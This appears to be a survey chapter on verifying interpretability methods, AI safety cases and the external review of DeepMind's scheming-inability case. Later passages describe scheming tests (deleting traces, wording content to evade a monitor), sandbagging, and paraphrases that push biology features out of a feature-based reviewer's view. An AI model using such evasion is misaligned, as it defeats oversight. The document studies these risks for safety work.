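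Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of h can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length, so the error isn't just random noise. Some of the predictable half may consist of features the autoencoder hasn't learned. The other half seems to contain fewer such features but still causes a proportional share of the increase in loss.

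As an abstraction, a replacement model merges all activations that have the same features. If a model recorded "this is a test" only in the part of its activations that the autoencoder drops, the feature list would look the same in a test and in ordinary use. An over-approximation would have to allow for the error. If no entry of e ever exceeds some δ in absolute value, the true activations always lie in a box that extends δ to either side of the reconstruction. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows why the usual averages are not enough, then calculates such bounds for real language models.

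### Rewording a sentence

They tested published replacement models for five language models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. They chose a word with many meanings in each sentence and paraphrased the text at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one earlier word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the earlier content words, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence.

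For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the paraphrases produced at the chosen word and drew a box around them. They then searched the box for the point whose 20 strongest features differed most from the original 20. Their measure of overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 that share s features score s/(40 − s), so ten shared features give 0.33. These are the scores in each model's worst layer:

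| Model and replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
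| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A score of 0.05 means that about two of the 20 features remain. The average over all layers is higher, between 0.37 and 0.79 for minor paraphrases.

One example is a request about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at that word concern biology, so a reviewer relying on features might block the request. The permitted change was as small as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the search found a point within that region where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight.

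However, there may not be a sentence that produces that point. If two recorded lists of activations differ in all 768 entries, the box around them has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of those are known to come from a sentence. The search may therefore overestimate what a paraphrase can do, for the same reason that interval analysis raises false alarms.

### A bound on the gap

Stable features are no use if they have nothing to do with the model. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would get a perfect overlap score. They therefore also look for the smallest δ such that, for every h in the box,

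|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every entry,

or |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for a transcoder TC. An attack that finds a large gap shows that δ can't be smaller than that, and a verifier based on bound propagation proves that some larger value is enough. For the Llama autoencoder, which has 131,072 features, the median limits in an early layer were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases. Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

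In an early layer of GPT-2, the proved gap for the autoencoder was below 1, about as much as paraphrasing changes the activations. The proved gap grew in later layers in every model. The attacks also found larger gaps in later layers, so looseness in the verifier's bounds doesn't fully explain the growth.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors. This lowered the proved bound by about 90% and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The bound was still loose, with a median of about 50 for boxes that typically extended only 0.69 from their centre. But for boxes that extended just 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

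The same calculations show which features stay in the top 20 under any attack within the box. A feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the original 20 features met this condition.

Some of the low overlap comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. A faithful replacement should show different features when the model computes something different, so low overlap doesn't prove that the replacement is wrong. But a reviewer who has read the features for one wording still knows little about the features for another.

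The bounds also hold only inside boxes that Ladner and Althoff built separately at each layer from recorded activations. Nobody has proved that every paraphrase stays inside them. A proof for the whole model would have to show that each layer maps every point in its box to a point in the next layer's box, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small for that. Larger boxes would loosen the bounds.

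*BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for combining the errors of separate layers. If replacing layer i adds an error of at most εᵢ, and layer j magnifies any difference in its input by at most Lⱼ, the total error is at most the sum of

εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × L_last

over all layers. With twelve layers and an error of 0.1 in each, the total is at most 1.2 if no layer magnifies errors, but the bound rises to 409.5 if each layer can double them. *BlockCert* proves the formula in the proof assistant Lean and applies it to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. However, it measures the errors on sample inputs and assumes the limits on magnification for the model as a whole, so the result is not a guarantee for all inputs.

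### Circuits at their worst

Researchers who look for circuits work with parts of the original model, so they don't need a replacement. They still have to show that the circuit behaves like the full model, and they have mostly tested this on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits match the full model worst. For each input, they kept the circuit's activations and replaced all other activations with those from a different input. They measured the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is 0 when the two agree exactly.

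| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Next parameter in a code comment | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| A later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The first task uses sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. The circuit often did worst when the object was a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. These are ordinary sentences from the original task, and the test set had only eight objects, so other objects could be worse. The circuit for years held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. (The test was harsher than the original ones, because it paired inputs that differed in more than the names or numbers.)

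Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sampling with proof. Their algorithm starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays close to the network:

|C(z) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a continuous region.

To check this, they join the circuit C and the network N into one larger network with a shared input, much like the self-composition that verifiers use to check secrecy. A variant lets the activations outside the circuit take any value they could have for some region of inputs.

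They tested small image classifiers and compared the results with those from the same algorithm using sampled inputs. The table gives average circuit sizes, measured in neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and in image filters for the others.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Seconds to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
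| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 |

All the certified circuits held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger. The sampling version took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can look minimal when it isn't. Suppose a network should output x₂, and a circuit uses XOR to combine the outputs of three components, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit's output is correct. The circuit looks minimal because removing any single component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct. An explanation of this circuit would wrongly give x₁ a role. They prove that their algorithm avoids this mistake if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions on the certified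 regions that ensure this property.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a narrower claim, but on language models. An *attention head* gives each word in a text a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that word. One of the paper's certificates guarantees that a head's largest weight stays on the same word when the numbers representing the text change slightly. The method uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, the ranges allow the second weight to equal the first. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

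Earlier research had given two heads in GPT-2's first layer the same role, finding repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, and with changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head as stable in every case and the other in 1.7% of cases. The less stable head was already less consistent on the unaltered sentences, behaving as expected in 36 of 60. In a toy model with 1,218 parameters, however, the more stable head was less useful, because the task needed attention that depends on the content.

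These regions are tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region contains no other sentence. Computing time per sentence rises steeply, from about 5 seconds in GPT-2's first layer to 2,700 seconds in the second layer of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). There the method certified 41% of cases, although attacks broke only 9%. Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but this is weaker than a proof.

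### Proofs built from explanations

A mechanistic explanation can also help prove something about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running such a model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves how accurate it is, but a good explanation of the model should make a shorter proof possible.

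Their explanation is that the model gives far more attention to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to. The proof uses a theorem that, for models of this type, success on certain sequences with at most three different numbers guarantees success on many others. Checking only the first group reduced the work from about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations to 2²⁵, and still proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9%. Using more of the explanation reduced the work to 2²¹ operations, but lowered the guaranteed minimum accuracy to 70.2%.

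Wherever the explanation is silent, the proof assumes the worst. An incorrect explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Causal abstraction lacks this protection, since an incorrect explanation can get a perfect score there. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, state it as a requirement on the program V that checks the proof:

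V(model, explanation) ≤ true accuracy, for every explanation, right or wrong.

Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, for which earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations. They could not get a useful bound from either explanation. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee was three times faster than trying every input.

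Worst-case error bounds become loose when they combine small errors. Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices slightly, and the worst-case bound on the error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. This is the same problem as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The real errors mostly don't build up, but nobody has a short description of why, so the proof can't use that fact.

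Models with MLPs are harder still. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained the MLP in transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the areas approximates an integral with a known value. This let them bound the MLP's error with work proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every input.

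All these proofs needed a person to work out the explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder with a single set of features for many layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within an MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Even a tight bound of this kind concerns average performance. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the small transformer might still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and the bound doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. The method can handle other measures, but someone has to define them formally, and "harmless advice" is much harder to define than "the largest of four numbers".

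### Does the refinement loop carry over?

In one case it carries over completely. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) explains a classifier's decision by finding a *sufficient* set of inputs, such as pixels, meaning that while these keep their values, no permitted change to the others can alter the answer. Checking this on a large network is slow, so the method merges neurons to make a smaller network whose output ranges contain the original outputs. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the set may still be sufficient for the original, so the method enlarges the smaller network and tries again. As that network grows, the sets shrink until no pixel can be removed. This shows which inputs matter, but not how the network uses them.

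Explanations of mechanisms can be checked and refined in some of the same ways. When a circuit and the full model disagree about a sentence that mentions a necklace, running each once can confirm the mismatch. The researcher can then look for the missing components and add them. Similarly, Ladner and Althoff suggest that if an autoencoder's gap stays large despite retraining, it probably needs more features. At worst, a circuit would grow to include the whole model, making it perfectly faithful but useless as an explanation.

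Most of this work lacks the exhaustive check that starts each round. Interpretability researchers usually test a sample of inputs and stop when they find no more mismatches. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 random samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a limit that the divergence exceeds on at most 1% of inputs. No number of random samples gives a limit for the worst input, and someone trying to misuse a model will look for that input.

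The certified methods check every point in a region, but for language models the region consists of activations or word representations instead of texts. This makes it difficult to check whether a mismatch is real, which is otherwise easy. If the verifier finds a mismatch at some point in one of Ladner and Althoff's boxes, running the model on the original sentence won't settle this. Someone would have to find a text that produces those activations, or prove that none exists.

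## How a safety case abstracts a system

Nobody has verified a large language model as a whole or fully explained how one works, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it. A safety case sets out the reasoning for such a decision. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a British military guide, Britain required safety cases for nuclear sites from 1965, and for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, which killed 167 people. Earlier rules had mostly prescribed particular precautions, whereas under a safety case the operator chooses the precautions and has to show that they are enough.

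### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "this system is safe enough". *Evidence* is the data behind a claim, and the *argument* explains why the evidence and the smaller claims support the larger one. The *context* fixes the system and setting that the claims are about. Here is an invented fragment for an AI coding assistant:

| Part | Content |
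|---|---|
| Context | The assistant proposes changes to one company's software and cannot put them live itself |
| Top claim | Fewer than five serious security flaws a year reach the live software |
| Sub-claim 1 | The assistant writes about 200 serious flaws a year |
| Sub-claim 2 | An automatic scanner catches 90% of them |
| Sub-claim 3 | The engineers who review each change catch 90% of them |
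| Argument | A flaw goes live only if both checks miss it, and 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 |
| Evidence | Records of past flaws, and a trial with planted ones |

A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false or its support too weak. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, engineers near a deadline may approve changes without reading them, so sub-claim 3 may be false. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the planted flaws may have been easier to spot than real ones. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the step from the sub-claims to the top claim. For example, the scanner and the engineers might tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the multiplication wrong.

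As an abstraction, the fragment replaces a neural network, a scanner, a team of engineers and their deadlines with three numbers.

### Two meanings of "sound"

In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so the conclusion of a sound argument is always true. In verification, soundness is a property of a method of analysis, and researchers can prove it before anyone uses the method on a particular system.

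Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use "sound" in a sense close to the logical one. They want the reasoning in a safety case to be as nearly deductive as possible, so that any remaining doubt concerns the premises. The coding fragment becomes deductive if its author adds the premise that the two checks miss flaws independently. The arithmetic then follows, but someone still has to find out whether the premise is true. Calling a safety case sound in this sense expresses confidence in its premises, but doesn't mean anyone has proved that the description covers everything the system can do.

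### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling, collected in a compartment next to a fuel tank, and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that proper care in preparing it would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

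Several of the safety case's statements about the aircraft were false, as the Military Aviation Authority recounts. It described the compartment as having a fire detection and suppression system, but the compartment had none. It treated the pipe as in use only when the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It relied on insulation that had gaps. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although there had been 30 such leaks in 1988 alone. These errors break the fourth of the five premises, because the aircraft described did not match the one in service. Flight and ground crews could have corrected the errors, but they were hardly consulted.

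Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people responsible treated the safety case as paperwork, and Haddon-Cave (2017) later spoke of a culture of "paper safety". This carelessness makes the Nimrod poor evidence of how often careful safety cases fail, but better evidence of how they can fail, because careful people could make some of the same mistakes.

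### A hazard missing from the list

The overflow came from a valve just in front of the compartment. The safety case omitted the possibility that this fuel could run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through the joints, even though earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape and re-enter this way.

The Military Aviation Authority warns against a common shortcut, described by the safety researcher Tim Kelly, in which an author claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to a list. Let L be the listed hazards and H the real ones. The evidence concerns L, but safety depends on H, so the argument also needs

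H ⊆ L.

The list has to over-approximate the hazards, because one missing hazard can make the conclusion false. Including an imaginary hazard takes extra time but doesn't invalidate the reasoning.

Leaving a hazard out of a safety case is the same mistake as leaving out an arrow when drawing the abstract traffic light from memory, and it breaks the second premise. The argument may also lack the terms to describe a missing hazard, as with the yellow light. For example, nothing in the coding fragment concerns secrets, so an assistant that copies the company's passwords into public code would have the same safety case as one that never does.

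In verification, existential abstraction includes a transition for every concrete step, so no step can be missing as long as the concrete model is complete. But people writing a safety case have no complete description of H from which to derive L, so they cannot prove that L covers H. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that AI developers' safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety, especially about failures that are hard to predict and severe.

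### Claims that don't add up

The valve and the hot-air pipe both worked as designed. In Haddon-Cave's account of the most likely cause, no part of the aircraft failed. A safety case could therefore have made a true claim about every part and still been wrong about the aircraft as a whole.

*CoDefeater* (2024) describes the usual argument in a safety case as inductive, meaning that the sub-claims support the top claim without guaranteeing it. In the coding fragment, two flaws a year go live if the scanner and the engineers miss flaws independently, but 20 do if they miss exactly the same ones. All three sub-claims are true in both cases, but the top claim is false in the second.

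In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give a similar example about a drone that has to detect other aircraft. One premise of the argument is that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, because one sensor can correct another's errors. But when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies the errors they share.

In verification, proofs about parts don't automatically combine either, as the Wi-Fi handshake showed, but an engineer can state the missing step as a theorem and try to prove it, as Daggitt and colleagues did for the car in a crosswind. In a safety case, the missing step is usually a matter of judgement, though the author can sometimes replace it with a measurement. For example, the company could test both checks on the same planted flaws and measure the share that gets past both. To support the top claim, that share would have to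 be below 2.5%, or fewer than five in 200.

### Defeaters dismissed or lost

The Nimrod safety case listed the danger of fire from the hot-air pipe as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left the hazard "Open" and "Unclassified", and an unresolved hazard is a defeater for the claim that the aircraft is safe. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave found plainly wrong. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

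Wrongly dismissing a defeater is like mistaking a real counterexample for a false alarm. This parallel is also partial, because a refinement loop replays each counterexample on the concrete model to settle whether it is real, while experts often have to judge whether a defeater is serious, and they may disagree.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two safety experts had rated 171 defeaters written by a language model. The defeaters concerned a car's cruise control and the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The experts gave each one 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it described the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason it mattered. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is

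κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching ratings and pₑ the share expected by chance. For the reasons in the cruise control case, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 ratings, or 56%, when chance predicted about 57%, so kappa was slightly below zero. The best of the six kappas was 0.44. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, since both experts gave most of the reasons full marks, which makes agreement by chance very likely. The experts were also rating how well each defeater was written, so the study doesn't show how often experts would dismiss a true one.

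Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. It records who raised the defeater, what they assumed, how severe the problem could be and, if someone dismissed it, why. A later reviewer can then check that decision. The researchers acknowledge that people writing a safety case could still choose or leave out defeaters to make the case look strong, which they call "defeater hacking".

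A serious defeater can also get lost among trivial ones. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open and 30% unclassified, so H73 did not stand out. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases in general give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. This is the same problem faced by the reviewer with 1,000 alarms and time to check 100. Language models can now produce many defeaters, which may reveal more real problems but also lengthens the list. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a way to rank defeaters so that a team investigates the most significant first.

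### When the list runs out

Under the rules Barrett and colleagues describe, a safety case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Accepting some doubts is reasonable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) leaves several defeaters open in an example about a coding agent, and argues that they matter less because the case also relies on controls around the agent.

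People may stop looking for defeaters once they have finished the list. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. A case with three trivial defeaters, all resolved, scores 3|3. If a reviewer then finds a serious fourth, the score becomes 3|4, which looks worse even though the reviewer now knows more about the system.

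A review that stops when reviewers find no more defeaters gives weaker assurance than a refinement loop that stops when no alarms remain. The loop's last step checks every run of the abstract model, so the absence of alarms is a proof, whereas the reviewers may only have run out of time or ideas. The review is more like the counterexample search that returns "true" whenever it finds nothing, and its reliability depends on how hard the reviewers looked. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two reviewers each examined every element in one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work, which made the search more thorough but did not make its result a proof.

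### Justifying a release after the fact

The Nimrod's dangerous design came about in three steps. Engineers fitted the hot-air pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case came more than a decade after the last step, by which time removing the hazard meant modifying a fleet in service.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan accuse developers of advanced AI of a similar mistake in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In other industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, but work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model. According to Feakins and colleagues, the resulting argument is that the model is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because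 of decisions engineers made throughout development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument.

They add that the argument for borrowing the method rests on its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. AI developers can't rely on that record if they leave out the practices behind it.

An alternative approach to safety cases traces each hazard through development. One such hazard is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The developer first asks whether it can remove the hazard, such as by removing the relevant texts from the training data. Because this won't eliminate the hazard, the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, then adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case records each step with its evidence, and monitoring continues after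 release.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that writing down an explicit argument is a good way to test a developer's reasoning about risk, and that it gives company boards and regulators an assessment of a particular system. An argument about the finished model is also directly relevant to the decision to release it. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise this approach, acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the system's whole life and that later work from the UK AI Security Institute mentions steps during development, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

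The comparison with engines is limited because engineers can calculate what a turbine blade of their chosen shape will do, while AI developers choose data and training methods and then have to discover what the network has learned. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a network than about an engine, and a safety case for a network has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Those tests may mislead if the model can recognise them, which is a good reason to want evidence from earlier stages as well.

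Tracing hazards through development gives people more chances to notice a hazard while they can still remove it, but it doesn't establish that H ⊆ L. In their fully worked example, Feakins and colleagues cover two hazardous events, which they present as two of many.

### Proof relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to replace most of this judgement with proof. They argue that tests can't give strong guarantees, because testers may overlook a failure and conditions change after release. Their proposal has three parts:

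1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model has to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, but a safety case cannot prove that the model does so.

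Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank higher still. "Sound" here has the same meaning as in program verification, but extended to probabilities and applied to the physical world instead of a program. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

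People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is an over-approximation, so it can cause false alarms. If the engineers in the model of the software company can approve every change unread, the verifier can't prove that fewer than five flaws go live. The proof may succeed if they are assumed to read everything, but then it no longer covers an engineer who approves a change unread near a deadline.

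Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. The first is that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound falls with time, like the one for shields. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which no proof inside the model can do.

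Their second reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can check. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour can have both.

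The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage over an informal argument, but an explicit model can still leave out the fuel valve.

Feakins and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks because people have long doubted that such methods are practical even for simpler software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make theorem proving much easier. Better provers would help with the third part of the proposal, but they can't establish whether the world model is accurate or the specification captures what people mean by harm. A rule against harmful advice, for example, also needs a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice.

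Work on the world model was still at an early stage in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the error of the learned abstraction can be measured. Such measurements could help justify a value for ε, at least in situations like those where the agent collected its data.

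In *Towards Safe World Models*, a general survey of learned world models, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone. Errors can also enter through what the system observes, what it remembers, and how it evaluates and carries out its plans. In Yu's view, the link between a model's behaviour and safety in operation still needs better measurement.

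## Frontier AI safety arguments against later evidence

Nobody has a world model good enough to support a proof about a large language model, so AI developers argue mainly from tests of what a model can do. In a 2025 safety case, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities needed for *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they describe it as unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its weaknesses.

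### The case that a model cannot scheme

DeepMind's case is an *inability* argument. It leaves open whether the model has good aims, which is harder to establish, and argues that the model could not cause severe harm even with bad ones. Let S stand for stealth at the level of the best humans. Let A stand for basic *situational awareness*, which means that the model knows relevant facts about itself and its setting and can use them. The argument has two premises:

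1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both S and A.
2. This model lacks S or lacks A.

If both are true, the model can't cause severe harm. The logic is valid, so any doubt concerns the premises.

DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing AI systems with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to sabotage it.

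The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces. In another, it has to word forbidden content so that a monitoring program misses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model can complete its task only if it realises that it must change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The model failed widely on these tests too. It did better at influencing people. In a test of sabotaging decisions, current models swayed people's choices 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

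DeepMind itself listed several defeaters for its safety case. The comparison with human performance used very few people, the model might have underperformed on purpose, and AI systems might act too fast for human oversight. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within about four months.

### One component out of eleven

The reviewers could not find a description of the system the case covered, so they drew up their own. Their description lists eleven components, including the people who set tasks and check results, the software that assembles prompts and chains actions, the memory, the tools, the access rules and the monitors. DeepMind mainly tested one of them, the language model.

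The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A prompt may contain facts about where the model is running, and a memory can collect such facts over many sessions. Orchestration software can combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. A company could run the same model in two settings, one with no memory and few permissions, the other with a large memory and access to everything. The model's test scores are the same in both, so a safety case built on those scores would be the same for both. The fourth of the five premises fails here because what DeepMind tested differs from what a company would run.

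The first premise of the inability argument has counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. Both show that a single change can do great damage once it passes ordinary checks. (Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves chose as a threshold for severe harm, since DeepMind's case didn't define the term. CrowdStrike's is above it.)

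The headline claim of DeepMind's case is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Even if one reads the case as being about scheming rather than accidents, this claim also covers harm from a misaligned model that makes no attempt to hide.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They gave their answers in words, because they thought exact probabilities would be too subjective:

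| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse on them than people do | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

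We can learn a fair amount from the tests about how the model behaves in them, but much less about what it could do in use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are configuration tests that vary one idea, so only about three are distinct. A model might also fail the tests because it gives up too easily, uses tools badly, or understands its situation but chooses not to act on it.

Because of the "or" in the second premise, the argument still works if DeepMind is wrong about stealth but right about awareness. But a model could fail both sets of tests for the same reason, by recognising them and deliberately underperforming, which is known as *sandbagging*. Similarly, the scanner and the engineers at the invented software company might miss the same flaws. Testing for awareness is also somewhat circular, since the more aware a model is, the better it can hide its awareness from the tests. DeepMind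 acknowledged that a model might sandbag but gave no argument that ruled it out.

More tests of the same kind would not be enough. The reviewers note that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. In the pedestrian example, 300 tests without a miss support a miss rate of at most about 1%. By the same calculation, supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble real use.

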